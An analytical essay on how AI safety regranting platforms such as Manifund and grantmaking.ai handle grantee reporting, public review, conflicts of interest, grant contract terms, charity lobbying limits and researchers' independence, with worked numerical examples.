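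Other funders may find what Nguyen's update said about money most valuable. The team hadn't yet drawn any of the grant, for logistical reasons, but still planned to spend it on a colleague's salary. She wrote that having the grant secured had helped the team budget and made it less hesitant about moving to the Bay Area. The grant therefore had an effect before anyone spent it, though not the same effect as paying for several months of research. She also expected to know in four or five months whether the team would need a lot more money or none, so donors knew when to ask again.

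The final report followed about five months later. Nguyen's Manifund profile shows only the form's headings for "results and major changes" and "spending", with no text under either. Unless the site has failed to display her answers, the project closed without a public account of its results. She withdrew the full $80,050 at about the same time. If the team had not started spending it, a request for a breakdown would have made more sense several months later.

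The Manifund update for the project on modelling the world sets out five steps, from defining mathematically what a well-structured model of the world is to writing the code. This helps a funder see that the researcher is still on the first step, which he expects to be the hardest. But he describes his progress as very promising on his "internal view", which an outsider can't easily check, so a funder learns mainly that he is still confident. Theoretical work may go well for a long time without producing anything that others can test.

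### Why grantees share good news or stay silent

Updates take time to write, and the main reward is a better chance of more funding. For example, Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, has posted links on Manifund to its yearly reviews, and each review was also an appeal for donations. Within a month or two of the 2025 review, Lightcone received four donations through Manifund totalling $145,000. The review probably helped, but people also tend to give at the end of the year, and some donors already knew Lightcone well.

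An organisation appealing for funding has a reason to write a long and careful review, but also a reason to choose favourable evidence. A researcher who plans to leave the field, or who has just found a job, gains very little from describing a project that didn't work, and may fear that future funders will find the description when they search for the researcher's name.

Some grantees have little to gain on Manifund even if their work goes well. Forethought's $365,000 in regrants was equal to about 7% of the $5.2 million it had raised in the 12 months before its proposal, so it has more reason to report to its larger funders. Joel Becker had used up his budget, so AI Digest and Lyptus could expect no more money from him unless someone topped it up. He could also get news of Lyptus from colleagues at METR who follow its work. Private conversations like these may be more candid than public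 updates, but they don't help funders who aren't part of them.

A missing update is hard to interpret because it has many innocent explanations. Suppose that 60 out of 100 projects go well, and that 60% of those grantees post an update but only 20% of the others do. Readers then see 36 updates from successful projects and eight from unsuccessful ones, so 82% of the updates describe a success, although only 60% of the projects went well. Of the 56 projects without an update, 24 went well, so a funder who treated silence as failure would misjudge 43% of them.

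These rates are invented, but the same calculation shows how wider reporting could make the updates more representative. If 90% of successful grantees and 70% of unsuccessful ones posted updates, 66% of the updates would describe a success, much closer to the true rate of 60%. Only 18 projects would have no update, and 12 of them would have been unsuccessful. The main problem is unreported failures, so getting the remaining successful grantees to post would do little to correct the bias.

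The Lyptus case suggests that grantees can sometimes report bad news and still get funding. Its application for bridge funding disclosed that the team had abandoned one study, overspent and run out of money. Becker still recommended the full amount it asked for, and then more. However, Lyptus could point to a published study that Becker's colleagues admired. A researcher with only an abandoned study to report would take a bigger risk by disclosing it.

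### How to get more useful reports

Reminders would be the simplest change. Clause 4.2 already allows the charity to ask for a report twice a year, so it could send these requests automatically. The 88 projects in the 2025 cycle would then produce at most 176 progress reports a year. Reading each one for 15 minutes would take 44 hours, or about one working week. Nguyen's update came at roughly six months, which fits a twice-yearly schedule, but Peters's report didn't, and two cases are too few to tell whether reminders work.

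Manifund's template for updates also has a question about what progress the grantee has made since the last one. Anthony Duong began his answer by saying that he had worked on Inspect for seven months instead of the planned two. He said he had worked mostly on the main software and turned to its collection of tests when he was blocked. His changes are in open-source code, so a funder can check them.

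A template can't make people answer, as the empty final report shows. The site could reject blank fields, but grantees could get around that by typing a single character. Asking about progress also encourages grantees to report good news, and they can answer the final report's question about "major changes" without giving reasons. It would be better to ask which of their original aims they have dropped, and why. Peters would then have had an obvious place for the missing sentence about his second study.

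The proposal form already asks applicants for the most likely causes and consequences of failure. In his proposal, Duong worried that he would take too long to learn the code or run out of work within a month. His examples of failure included making no significant improvement to Inspect and still not knowing whether the job suited him. Manifund could copy these answers into the final report and ask the grantee to respond to each one. This would take little effort and make it harder to redefine success afterwards.

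A later funder could compare a project's results with the original plan only if the applicant had written one. When Nanda gave $719 to Seer, a library that helps AI agents study the inside of models, the description attached to the signed agreement was a single sentence, and every question below it was blank. This is reasonable for such a small grant, especially as the sentence described work already done. A $50,000 grant documented the same way would leave a later funder with nothing to compare the results with.

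Platforms also need to keep the original text of proposals, because grantees can edit them. Habryka, for example, replaced Lightcone's description with the text of its 2025 review. This was reasonable because it gave donors newer information, but it makes old promises harder to find. Manifund's March 2026 agreement for Seer solves this by including the title and description as they were at signing, with a warning that the project page may have changed since.

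Forecasts recorded in advance would be more useful, if they are specific enough for someone else to check. At the end of 2023, the researcher behind the project on modelling the world predicted "intermediate solid results" by the end of 2025, on the way to solving AI alignment by about 2030. In *Research Agenda*, he looked back at this forecast and was fairly satisfied, because he had a plan for approaching the problem in a new way. People could disagree about whether a plan counts as a solid result. It would have been easier to check a forecast that he would prove a particular theorem, or that two named experts would judge the first step complete.

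Other grantees have made promises that could easily be turned into forecasts. Asterisk wanted each participant to write three blog posts. AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village* offered a new explainer or demo every six to eight weeks if its funding stayed level, or six to nine a year. But AI Digest warned against paying too much attention to figures such as page views. It expected its most important effects to be ones it might never hear about, such as a White House aide using one of its charts in a conversation. Forecasts of output are therefore much more useful for checking whether the work happened than for judging its impact.

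They could also discourage people from changing direction. If Peters had promised a finished study of when models choose to attack, he might have kept working on it to avoid publicly missing his goal, and the hacking study could have suffered. Asking for probabilities reduces this problem. An applicant could give a 60% chance of finishing the planned study and a 30% chance of switching to something better, so nobody would treat the switch as a broken promise. With enough forecasts, funders could also learn which applicants estimate their chances reliably.

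Holding back a final payment would give grantees a direct reason to report, but the payment has to be worth more than the time the report takes. If a report takes three hours at $50 an hour, it costs the grantee $150. Holding back 10% of a $5,000 grant, or $500, should easily be enough. On the $719 grant to Seer, 10% would be $72, which covers less than an hour and a half of work. On a $200,000 grant it would be $20,000, far more than necessary, so a fixed sum of about $500 makes more sense for larger grants.

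Withholding even a small sum can hurt a grantee who is short of money. Peters was already covering an overspend of around $20,000 himself, and holding back 10% of his two grants would have added $7,300 to that until he reported. Manifund staff would also have to read each report before releasing the money, or a grantee could collect the last payment by submitting two headings with nothing under them.

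## Public review and its limits

Grantees' reports are patchy, so most of the information outsiders can check about a regrant is published before the grant is paid. Manifund publishes the proposal, the offers and the regrantors' reasons, and anyone can comment. At the 2023 launch, its founders hoped this openness would build track records for regrantors, hold them to account and bring in useful feedback.

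### Who examines a proposal

The regrantor reviews the project first, often in private conversations before anyone posts a proposal. Other regrantors, donors and members of the public can then ask questions on the project page or offer money. Once the grantee has signed the grant agreement, the charity's staff check that the grant is legal and fits the charity's purpose, but they seldom reassess the research.

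This process doesn't require a second expert opinion. On Manifund's list for the 2025 cycle, 63 of the 88 projects had only one regrantor. The other 25 received about 64% of the money, so the larger projects usually had several backers. The main exception was Lyptus Research, which Joel Becker funded alone.

Regrantors who read a proposal and decide against it leave no public record unless they comment. A reader therefore can't tell whether ten experts turned a project down or nobody except its backer read it.

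### What the published reasons contain

Some rationales contain evidence that a later funder could hardly get any other way. Ethan Perez, who gave Forethought $100,000, wrote that its work had raised research areas that he and some of his collaborators hadn't previously considered or prioritised. Perez is a researcher who used the work himself, but one favourable account isn't enough to establish how useful it is to the wider field.

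Other rationales rest on personal knowledge. Thomas Larsen, who gave $40,000 to the acausal research project, said he had asked several people he trusted and heard only good things. He did not name the people he asked. If the other regrantors consulted the same people, their endorsements add little to his.

One reason Neel Nanda gave for his $60,000 grant to Asterisk's blogging fellowship was that "there's not adverse selection in funding this". Adverse selection is a risk when several funders have already examined a project and refused it, because the one who finally pays may be the one who missed its flaws. Nanda thought this project had slipped between funders rather than been rejected for its flaws, and a later donor could check that by asking those funders.

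A few regrantors also publish their doubts or conflicts of interest. Marius Hobbhahn put about half of his remaining budget into Lightcone Infrastructure but admitted that it was "not in the category of things I wanted to fund". He had meant to support individuals studying scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. Readers can infer that his expertise is less relevant to this grant than to one for scheming research. Lauren Mangla, who gave Lightcone $50,000, disclosed that her employer was working with it on new projects, so readers can discount her praise.

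Manifund's 2023 rules required regrantors to explain every grant, but compliance looks incomplete. Regrantors made 25 contributions to the eight best-funded projects of the 2025 cycle, counting each person once per project, and Manifund's record has a rationale for 19 of them. The other six total about $65,000, or 6% of the money the eight projects received. The largest is Mangla's $30,000 for acausal research. These regrantors may have given their reasons elsewhere.

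Even so, this is more than most small-grant funders publish. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *December 2021* report, a manager wrote that the write-ups had become shorter because the number of grants was growing and time was short. She expected to keep writing one sentence about most grants and more about the large or especially interesting ones. A one-sentence write-up describes what the fund paid for but rarely has room for doubts about the grant.

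### What a comment can change

Public comments have the clearest effects when they come from people with money. For instance, Sean Peters drew up much larger budgets for Lyptus after Becker's comments, though he followed less of Becker's advice about research.

Criticism from people without budgets has had less visible effect. The best example is a comment on Manifund's 2023 launch announcement, in which an anonymous reader objected that co-founder Austin Chen's partner held a $50,000 regranting budget despite having little experience. Chen replied that they were married, that she was building the site, and that they both held budgets to test it. He had told the main donor beforehand.

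She agreed that the arrangement looked bad but said that making grants had led her to improve the site, including the questions regrantors answer in their write-ups. Another reader thought $10,000 would be enough for testing. Chen disagreed because that would cover only one or two months of one person's salary, which is a single regrant. Manifund answered the objection with a public defense that donors could judge for themselves, but it did not change the arrangement.

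The argument also shows why people hold back criticism. The critic posted anonymously and said they worried about upsetting the couple, but readers still complained that the comment was hurtful. A researcher who doubts a colleague's proposal risks more, because the two may work together or need the same funders next year. Praise carries no such risk, so a page of friendly comments is weak evidence that nobody has doubts.

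Published lists of recommendations have the same slant. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, the blogger thezvi (2025) described organisations that he had come across as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and believed were doing good work. He offered to remove any organisation that asked, so a reader can't treat an organisation's absence from the list as a bad sign.

Nobody seems to have counted how often a comment stops a regrant, and a count would miss some effects. A regrantor who reads a good objection can quietly decide not to make an offer. Applicants may also write more carefully because they know experts will read the proposal.

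Openness helps projects reach new funders. Lightcone Commons, the new programme that uses the S-Process, takes applications from Manifund and grantmaking.ai, so a public proposal can reach its funders without another form. Early grants can have a similar effect. In May 2025 Hobbhahn and Chen together gave about $3,000 to a project called Split Personality Training. In August 2026 grantmaking.ai's round paid $50,000 for "Getting Split-Personality Training ready for deployment", according to Manifund's record. The small grants may have brought the project to the reviewers' attention, or its early results may have persuaded them anyway.

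### When funders copy one another

The more that later funders rely on earlier ones, the less their agreement means. Suppose half of all proposals deserve funding and each regrantor judges correctly 70% of the time. If three of them judge separately and all approve, the chance that the project deserves funding is

0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 93%

If the second and third simply follow the first, the chance is still 70%, but the project page looks exactly the same.

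Donors have financial reasons to let others give first, and those who wait are more likely to copy the others because they read everyone else's opinions before deciding.

The dates of Manifund's regrants don't show how much regrantors copy one another. For 17 of the 25 projects with several regrantors, all the grants came within one calendar month. One offer may have quickly attracted others, or several people may have liked the same new proposal. Either Ryan Kidd or Chen contributed to 23 of the 25 projects, so a later funder who counts the backers' names as independent votes is mostly counting the same two people.

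Copying the first funder is reasonable when that funder knows more. A donor with an hour to spare would probably do better to follow a specialist in the field than to trust a first impression. The donor still needs to know which endorsements came from someone who investigated. It would help if funders included a sentence in each rationale on whether they had already seen other offers.

### Track records without results

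Publishing regrantors' names and reasons lets donors compare regrantors' records, but only if someone finds out how the projects turned out. Manifund doesn't require regrantors to evaluate their own grants afterwards. The same gap exists outside regranting. A manager of a comparable fund once wrote that evaluating past grants seemed fairly important, but that the team had so little capacity that he wasn't sure if or when it would happen. He expected to keep some evaluations private because they would show which grantees the fund considered successful.

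Luck would still obscure the differences between regrantors. If one regrantor's grants succeed 50% of the time and another's 30%, and each makes ten grants, the weaker regrantor will do at least as well as the stronger one about 24% of the time. Becker made 11 grants in the 2025 cycle, so even a donor who knew exactly how they all turned out could make only rough comparisons. A donor could learn something sooner from the quality of a regrantor's reasoning, including whether the regrantor named the problems that later appeared.

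Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants compiled from public sources, makes it easier to see who has funded whom. To judge the funders, a donor would also need to know what the grants achieved.

### Conflicts of interest

The Future Fund allowed regrantors to fund people they knew, and thought a wide network helped make a regrantor effective. Regrantors had to disclose any conflict of interest, and staff could reject a grant because of it. When leopold and Beckstead announced the programme, an individual donor commented that a ban on funding acquaintances would have blocked several of his own most promising grants. He suggested marking such grants clearly and staking more of the regrantor's reputation on them. But the fund kept its regrantors' names private, so only its staff could check a grant against the regrantor's connections.

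Manifund also relies on disclosure and a staff check, which is stricter when a regrantor is involved in the project. But on Manifund the public can see the names and often the disclosure, as in Mangla's note on Lightcone. An outsider who knows of an undeclared connection can point it out, but risks the kind of reaction the critic got in 2023.

AI safety is a small field, so connections between funders, reviewers and grantees are hard to avoid. Nanda and Kidd paid for much of Gavin Leech's *Shallow Review* in 2024, and two years later Kidd and Leech were reviewing applications together for grantmaking.ai. The Long-Term Future Fund had supported Manifund's team before becoming one of the largest recipients of money through Manifund. The people who know a project best therefore often have a reason to judge it kindly, though none of these examples shows that anyone favoured a friend.

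Committee members with a conflict of interest can abstain and leave the decision to the others, as they did in an early round at the Long-Term Future Fund. When a regrantor with their own budget abstains, nobody is left to decide unless another regrantor happens to be interested. Refusing every conflicted grant would also mean turning down some good projects. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) gives complicated conflicts of interest as one reason why some good ideas went without funding. For large grants, the platform could instead ask a regrantor with a close connection to find one unconnected colleague willing to add a token sum and write a separate rationale.

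### grantmaking.ai's round

grantmaking.ai set out to make public review more systematic. The plan in *We're building grantmaking.ai* was to publish every application, review and decision, so that the community could learn from what got funded and why.

The team softened this plan before the $1 million round opened. According to *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, applications would be mostly public, but applicants could keep some sensitive details private. Donors could also request access to private comments by reviewers and other funders. The organisers had earlier worried that public criticism could harm people and projects, and had considered showing negative comments only to verified funders. Reviewers are probably franker in private comments, but applicants and the public may never see the most important objection.

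Three named reviewers judged the applications: Leech, Kidd and Marcus Abramovitch, a trader and forecaster who has donated over $1.5 million. Manifund wrote on the round's page that Leech was looking for critiques, tests of AI models and "weird maybe-cool ideas". Publishing a reviewer's tastes helps applicants decide whether to apply, but it also shows them what to emphasise.

The reviewers could see one another's scores. A reader of the announcement warned that they might anchor on the first few comments or on well-known names, and suggested collecting their first impressions privately and then recording how discussion changed them. The organisers had considered hiding the scores but decided not to for this round, and left open doing so in later ones. A simple test would be to hide the scores on half of the applications. If reviewers disagreed much more on that half, they had probably been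 influencing one another on the rest.

By 5 August 2026 the round had paid or offered $797,450 to 26 projects. Manifund's record includes short comments on the source of the recommendation for eight of those grants. Six name only Leech, one names Kidd and Abramovitch, and one links to a comment without naming anyone. The six grants that name only Leech total $223,000, or 40% of the money paid by then. Other reviewers may have agreed with him, but for these grants the panel seems to have worked much like a regrantor with a shared budget. It moved quickly but gave up much of the protection a panel can offer against one person's mistakes.

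The organisers also set aside $100,000 of the million as regranting budgets for the best commenters, but hadn't paid any out by 5 August. The account still held $202,550 that wasn't committed to any project, enough for the commenters' budgets and about $100,000 of further grants. grantmaking.ai doesn't seem to have published how many applications it received or what the comments changed, so it is hard to say whether public review improved its choices.

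Budgets for commenters are a good way to find people who notice things the reviewers missed. But if the organisers choose the winners soon after the round, before any project has produced results, they will be rewarding comments that seem convincing but may not turn out to be right. The organisers listed popularity contests and attempts to game the platform among its risks. They could reduce both by giving out part of the $100,000 now and the rest a year later, once they can compare the comments with the projects' results.

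### How often reviewers agree

Research suggests that even careful reviewers of scientific grants can disagree widely. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, and had 43 reviewers assess 25 real applications. The scores showed no agreement about which applications were better. Reviewers also differed in how they turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score.

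The test was hard because the institutes had eventually funded all 25 projects, 16 at the first attempt and nine after the applicants revised them. Reviewers might agree much more if the set included hopeless applications. The result therefore suggests that expert review may not be able to rank good proposals against one another, but it doesn't show that such review is useless. Many regrantors face that same ranking task once they have set aside the proposals that nobody would fund.

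Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on AI safety grants. Future Fund staff estimated that they agreed with about 80% of regrants by value, but this isn't comparable because they were looking at projects a regrantor had already recommended, rather than choosing independently from the same pool.

Averaging several scores helps if reviewers agree at least a little. If r is the correlation between two reviewers' scores, the average of k reviewers' scores has a reliability of

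k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

This is the expected correlation between that average and the average from another k similar reviewers. If r is 0.2, three reviewers give a reliability of 0.43 and nine give 0.69. If r is zero, as it effectively was among the NIH reviewers, adding reviewers won't help. The formula also assumes that reviewers score independently, so if they copy one another, adding more improves reliability less than the formula predicts.

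Adding reviewers is expensive for small grants. If nine people each spent two hours on an application, at $50 an hour, the review would cost $900, which is 18% of a $5,000 grant but 1.8% of a $50,000 one. Reviewers also have to read the applications properly. As a recommender, thezvi spent well over the required hours and still couldn't seriously investigate every promising application, so he relied substantially on rules of thumb. For small grants, it makes more sense to accept that one regrantor's refusal means little and let applicants try another. This gives overlooked projects a second chance, but it also makes harmful ones more likely to find an optimistic backer.

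### What openness costs applicants

Proposals on Manifund are public, including those that aren't funded. Of the 654 people who applied for an ACX grant in 2025, 612 received nothing. Astral Codex Ten explained that many of their ideas were great, but that the programme lacked money, had conflicts or couldn't evaluate them deeply enough. Someone who later finds an unfunded public proposal can't see which of these reasons applied and may assume the proposal was weak.

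Private refusals can also leave applicants frustrated by a lack of feedback. *hamp's shortform*, by a volunteer community builder, describes a generic rejection email from EA Funds that offered none but asked for feedback on the application process. Public comments could be more useful to applicants, but if a proposal gets neither funding nor comments, its author learns no more than they would from a form letter.

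Proposals also expose people's finances and plans. Anyone could read that Peters had gone without pay before Lyptus asked for bridge funding. If someone asks for six months' salary so they can leave a job, their employer may find out. A proposal posted early could also let a better-funded team start on the same idea, though some AI safety applicants would welcome that.

When an early proposal mentioned medical expenses in 2023, a commenter thought only donors should see such details. Chen answered that ideally almost nothing would be private except dangerous information, such as how to build a bomb, though he gave about a 30% chance that Manifund would change its approach within a year. Another commenter noted that public proposals expose people with rare names more, because the proposal may appear in every search for their name, while someone called John Smith is hard to find. This commenter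 suggested making the pages harder to find through search engines, which would protect applicants without hiding anything from funders who use the site.

Some research shouldn't have a fully public application. A plan to test whether an AI model will help make a pathogen might have to describe the weakness the researchers hope to find. When Manifund launched its regranting programme, it advised people with sensitive projects to apply instead to the Long-Term Future Fund (which has since closed), the Survival and Flourishing Fund or Open Philanthropy. grantmaking.ai's option of withholding details lets reviewers read the sensitive part while the public sees the general purpose. Some applicants in sensitive areas do use public platforms: grantmaking.ai's round paid $38,000 for a project on poisoning attacks against biological AI agents.

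Other funders have chosen different compromises:

| Funder | Who can read applications | How projects enter |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund | Anyone | Anyone can post a proposal |
| grantmaking.ai | Anyone, except for some private details | Anyone can apply |
| Lightcone Commons | Participating funders and evaluators | Anyone can apply, and evaluators can recommend others |
| FAR.AI | Not public | Nomination by an expert |

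Lightcone Commons keeps much of the benefit of shared review without publishing applications. Before committing any money, funders can read all the applications and almost all the evaluations. They can also see evaluators' records. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (thezvi, 2026) says the only restriction on taking part was trust that people would respect necessary confidences. Evaluators receive 2% of the money that funders allocate through them, which gives them more reason than unpaid commenters to spend time on reviews. But funders must be giving away at least $100,000 that year, so knowledgeable outsiders without that much to give can't see the applications or correct mistakes in them.

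FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation with a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy for this purpose, is even more closed. According to its *Grantmaking* page, it can consider only researchers nominated by experts with strong track records, because it has limited capacity to evaluate applications. Nomination spares applicants public rejection and the work of writing proposals that nobody has time to read, but it excludes researchers whom no nominator knows.

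## How much control researchers keep

Independence for a researcher means choosing the question, changing the plan when the work turns out differently than expected, and publishing the result. Manifund's grant agreement mostly lets researchers decide what to publish, and lets them change the plan with permission. It does little to protect their choice of question, because they make that choice before they sign, while they are still seeking funding.

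### Discretion, changes and publication

Only the grantee and Manifund's charity sign the agreement, so a regrantor has no contractual power over a project. However, one regrantor, Austin Chen, also signs for the charity.

Under clause 6.3 of Manifund's August 2026 agreement, an organisation must use the grant only for the project, but otherwise "retains full discretion and control" over the money, within the limits of the charity's tax status. With $50,000 to build a dataset, it could probably hire two junior researchers instead of one senior one without asking. Some foundations allow much less freedom. The United States-Japan Foundation's *Grant Standard Contract Terms and Conditions* require prior approval for spending that departs from the budget, and allow only economy-class travel.

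Clause 6.3 appears in the form for organisations but not in the forms for individuals that Manifund used in March and July 2026. All three forms make the grantee solely responsible for the work's content and distribution, so individuals probably have much the same freedom in practice. In return, grantees agree to cover claims against the charity that arise from their projects. A researcher who damages a company's systems while testing a hacking tool might have to pay the charity's legal costs too.

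Under clause 2.2, any substantive change to the project needs the charity's written approval. The agreement doesn't define "substantive". A new research question would surely count, while a switch to different software probably wouldn't. A regrantor's encouragement doesn't replace the charity's approval.

Spending a grant on a different project without permission can be riskier than failing at the original one. The charity could ask for all of the money back, even if the new project is better, because the limit on repayments for poor progress doesn't apply. Manifund doesn't seem to have published any case where this happened.

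Researchers must publish funded work, and clause 11 also requires them to give the charity a permanent licence to publish it. The licence is non-exclusive, so researchers can also publish the work in a journal or on a blog, though a journal that demands exclusive rights might object. Neither the charity nor the regrantor has a right to approve a paper before publication. The nearest thing to editorial control is clause 5.1(b), which lets the charity withhold or reclaim money if a project isn't consistent with the charity's "good name and reputation". This wording is vague enough to worry researchers whose findings might embarrass the charity.

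The duty to publish also restricts researchers who would rather keep a dangerous result private. For example, someone who finds an easy way to extract weapons knowledge from a model would need to negotiate an exception. Manifund has some grantees sign modified agreements outside its site, so different terms are possible.

### How Neuronpedia changed direction

In 2023 Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, built Neuronpedia, a game in which players tried to explain what individual neurons in a language model respond to. Chen gave him $2,500 that July. On Manifund's project page, *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen described this as a retroactive grant for the working demo. He estimated that the work would have cost $10,000 to $20,000 at market rates, and said he had little idea whether the game would help AI safety. Another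 commenter asked why the network couldn't generate the explanations itself.

Lin used about $25,000 from another funder to keep developing the game and add features for researchers. He then worked with Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher, to upload about 295,000 pages of results from sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret. Around the start of 2024, Lin announced that he was dropping the game to focus on software for interpretability researchers.

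Lin doesn't seem to have asked for permission on the project page, and he probably didn't need it. Chen had paid for something that already existed, so the grant didn't tie Lin to the game. A retroactive grant leaves a researcher freer than a contract for future work does, but it may not pay for the next step. The $2,500 would have lasted less than four days at the $250,000 a year Lin later asked for. His earlier funding had all run out by 9 February 2024, and he was paying for the site himself. The Long-Term Future Fund later supported the site.

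Bloom checked with his two main funders and Neel Nanda before changing direction, and they all supported the change. He explained in a Manifund update that he had set out to study models trained on simple simulated worlds, but progress had been slow and some researchers thought he might need to change course. He wanted to work on sparse autoencoders in language models instead. He doesn't mention asking the charity, whose permission the 2026 agreements would require. In practice, researchers may think of the regrantor, rather than the charity, as the person to ask.

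Researchers can also include possible changes in the proposal, as thebes did in *Fund thebes' model tinkering* in 2025. Thebes is the pen name of Theia Vogel, who writes open-source tools for experimenting with language models. Vogel offered a tutorial and some software for $5,000. For $10,000, Vogel would also try to build a plugin for faster experiments and, if that proved impossible, would spend the money on related tools or "open-ended research". Vogel wouldn't need new permission to switch to one of these alternatives because the proposal already included them. However, a very open proposal gives donors less to judge.

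Very open-ended grants can also cause legal problems. In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund wanted to support six months of general research by John Wentworth, whose safety work it had funded before. It recommended the $50,000 grant to a private funder instead, because such general work might fall outside what a charity could fund. The fund intended to make similar grants itself in future.

### Limits on political work

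US tax law bans 501(c)(3) charities from supporting or opposing candidates and limits how much they can spend on trying to influence legislation, or lobbying. Clause 3 of Manifund's agreement applies the campaigning ban to grantees and rules out any use of the money that is inconsistent with charitable status, though it doesn't mention lobbying by name. According to Manifold for Charity, grantees also agree not to lobby, a term the charity removes only in rare cases. It keeps its total lobbying spending within a legal limit called the expenditure test.

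Under that test, a charity can spend on lobbying up to 20% of its first $500,000 of charitable spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, with a cap of $1 million. For a charity that spends $2 million a year, roughly what Manifund paid out in 2023, the limit in thousands of dollars is

100 + 75 + 50 + 25 = 250

At most a quarter of that, or $62,500, can be spent on grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to press legislators about a particular measure.

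These limits mattered to Holly Elmore, who asked for $85,000 on Manifund in July 2023. She had left her job as a researcher to organise a popular movement for a moratorium on frontier AI development. She budgeted $50,000 for six months' pay, $10,000 for travel, $10,000 for events and other costs, and $15,000 as a buffer. Her ideas included articles, demonstrations, local political action and suing AI companies.

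Elmore (2023) worried in a comment that political advocacy might put the proposal outside Manifund's scope, and discussed this with its staff. She edited the proposal to include only activities a charity can fund, but warned that some might still count towards Manifund's lobbying allowance. If the whole $85,000 had counted as grassroots lobbying, it would have exceeded the limit calculated above. Much of it probably wouldn't have counted, because a general argument for a pause isn't grassroots lobbying unless it refers to specific legislation and urges people to act on it.

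The restrictions apply only to the grant, so a grantee can still lobby with other money. Elmore, for example, opened a separate GoFundMe appeal. But one person on a small salary can't easily prove which hours each donor paid for. Larger groups can divide the work between two legal entities. The advocacy group HIC, founded in 2026, has a 501(c)(3) for public education and training volunteers, and a 501(c)(4) for work involving candidates. A 501(c)(4) is a type of non-profit with more freedom to lobby and campaign.

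Manifund's site is still open to political groups. AIPN, a 501(c)(4), used Manifund in 2025 to seek $100,000 for lobbying, about a fifth of which would go to outside lobbying firms. If Manifund's charitable spending that year was about $6 million, the same formula gives a limit of $450,000, so one such grant could use more than a fifth of it. Elmore later founded PauseAI US and wrote in *AMA*, a question-and-answer thread, that its two main activities are protesting and lobbying. In a comment first posted on Manifund, one donor reported giving PauseAI US $90,000.

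These rules rarely affect researchers who test models or prove theorems. They matter more to policy researchers, who can usually publish a balanced analysis of a bill but may need other funding to campaign for it. The rules clearly allow some advocacy, since Ryan Kidd gave $10,000 in October 2025 to a persuasion campaign for an AI treaty between the US and China.

### How regranting can widen independence

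A researcher with several possible funders can more easily reject advice from one of them. Suppose each funder decides separately and has a 30% chance of paying for the next stage. If a researcher has only one funder and loses their support by rejecting their advice, the chance of funding falls from 30% to zero. With four funders, losing one lowers the chance that at least one pays from 76% (1 − 0.7⁴) to 66%.

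Manifund argues that regranting decentralises the field by starting new independent organisations instead of concentrating talent in AI companies or large charities. But researchers have fewer separate funders than the number of regrantors suggests. In the 2025 cycle, Nanda and Joel Becker together controlled about 40% of the money. Regrantors also talk to one another, so a researcher who falls out with one may lose the support of others.

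Researchers also don't need a university or laboratory to manage their money; Lin, Bloom and Vogel all received grants without one. Vogel was doing research as a side project and wouldn't have thought of applying if Becker hadn't got in touch. Becker wanted to support people who know language models well but are sceptical about the risks of AI, because he hoped their findings would bring both sides closer to the truth. He let Vogel choose the topics, so the grant gave a sceptic more time for research without requiring any particular conclusion.

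Regrantors can also fund work on subjects that other funders avoid. ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, had been running on $35,000 a year when Becker and Evan Hubinger gave it a total of $37,000 in 2023 and 2024. Richardson quotes Becker as saying that philanthropists were afraid to fund work on China, partly because they lacked expertise and partly for political reasons, and that advertisers could be nervous too. The money let ChinaTalk's founder do less paid consulting, which made him less dependent on clients.

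### Advice, public attention and short grants

Manifund presents feedback, introductions and mentoring from regrantors as benefits for grantees. They often are, but a grantee may find it hard to refuse advice from someone who could give them their next grant. A regrantor who is also the grantee's mentor knows the work well, but the pressure is greater because a student who disagrees could lose a supervisor, a reference and a funder at once. Manifund encouraged this combination in 2025, when it said it would rather see Hubinger fund people he had mentored than fund MATS, the programme that trained them, because the mentees had less money and visibility.

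None of the cases above shows a regrantor forcing a researcher to change topic. Lyptus Research resisted some of Becker's research advice, and he still increased its grant. Bloom asked for approval of a change he already wanted to make. Vogel, however, invited anyone interested in giving more than the listed amounts to suggest priorities. Such an invitation can lead to useful collaboration, but it can also let a funder influence research without changing the contract.

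Funding researchers publicly can encourage them to choose work that looks good quickly. In his update, Bloom compared his results with the reception of his two posts on the forum LessWrong, neither of which was very popular, and admitted that he couldn't claim to have advanced the field much. He had already secured six more months of funding from another programme, which probably made it easier to be candid. A researcher about to run out of money might describe the same results more favourably.

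Public commenters can also favour certain kinds of research. When Thane Ruthenis sought funding for his theoretical project on how AI systems could model the world, a commenter on Manifund praised his thinking but said the main reason not to fund it was scepticism about theory compared with experiments. The commenter admitted to being a fairly junior researcher with limited taste in theory. Thomas Larsen still gave $40,000. Researchers can pursue a question that others doubt if one budget holder supports them.

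Short grants make it harder to take that kind of risk, and the study of Hughes investigators suggests that longer, more flexible funding can encourage ambitious work. Braun, an AI safety researcher, wrote that job and funding incentives are biased against ambitious research because funders struggle to judge proposals without short-term milestones, especially from people without an obvious record. He thought more varied sources of funding would help, but said the problem probably exists in any field and might not be easy for grantmakers to fix.

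### Do regrantors' employers influence the grants?

When Manifund announced its first ten regrantors for 2025, it listed their employers. The table combines that list with Manifund's record of regrants from April 2025 to June 2026. The totals are approximate because most grant amounts in the record are rounded.

| Regrantor | Employer in the announcement | Total given | Largest recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
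| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | $450,000 | Forethought |
| Joel Becker | METR | $350,000 | Lyptus Research |
| Gavin Leech | Arb Research | $168,000 | A feature film |
| Richard Ngo | Independent | $120,000 | Apart Research |
| Lauren Mangla | Constellation | $100,000 | Lightcone Infrastructure |
| Thomas Larsen | AI Futures Project | $100,000 | Two projects equally |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Apollo Research | $83,000 | Lightcone Infrastructure |
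| Lisa Thiergart | SL5 Task Force | None listed | – |
| Aidan O'Gara | Longview | None listed | – |
| Tamay Besiroglu | Mechanize | None listed | – |

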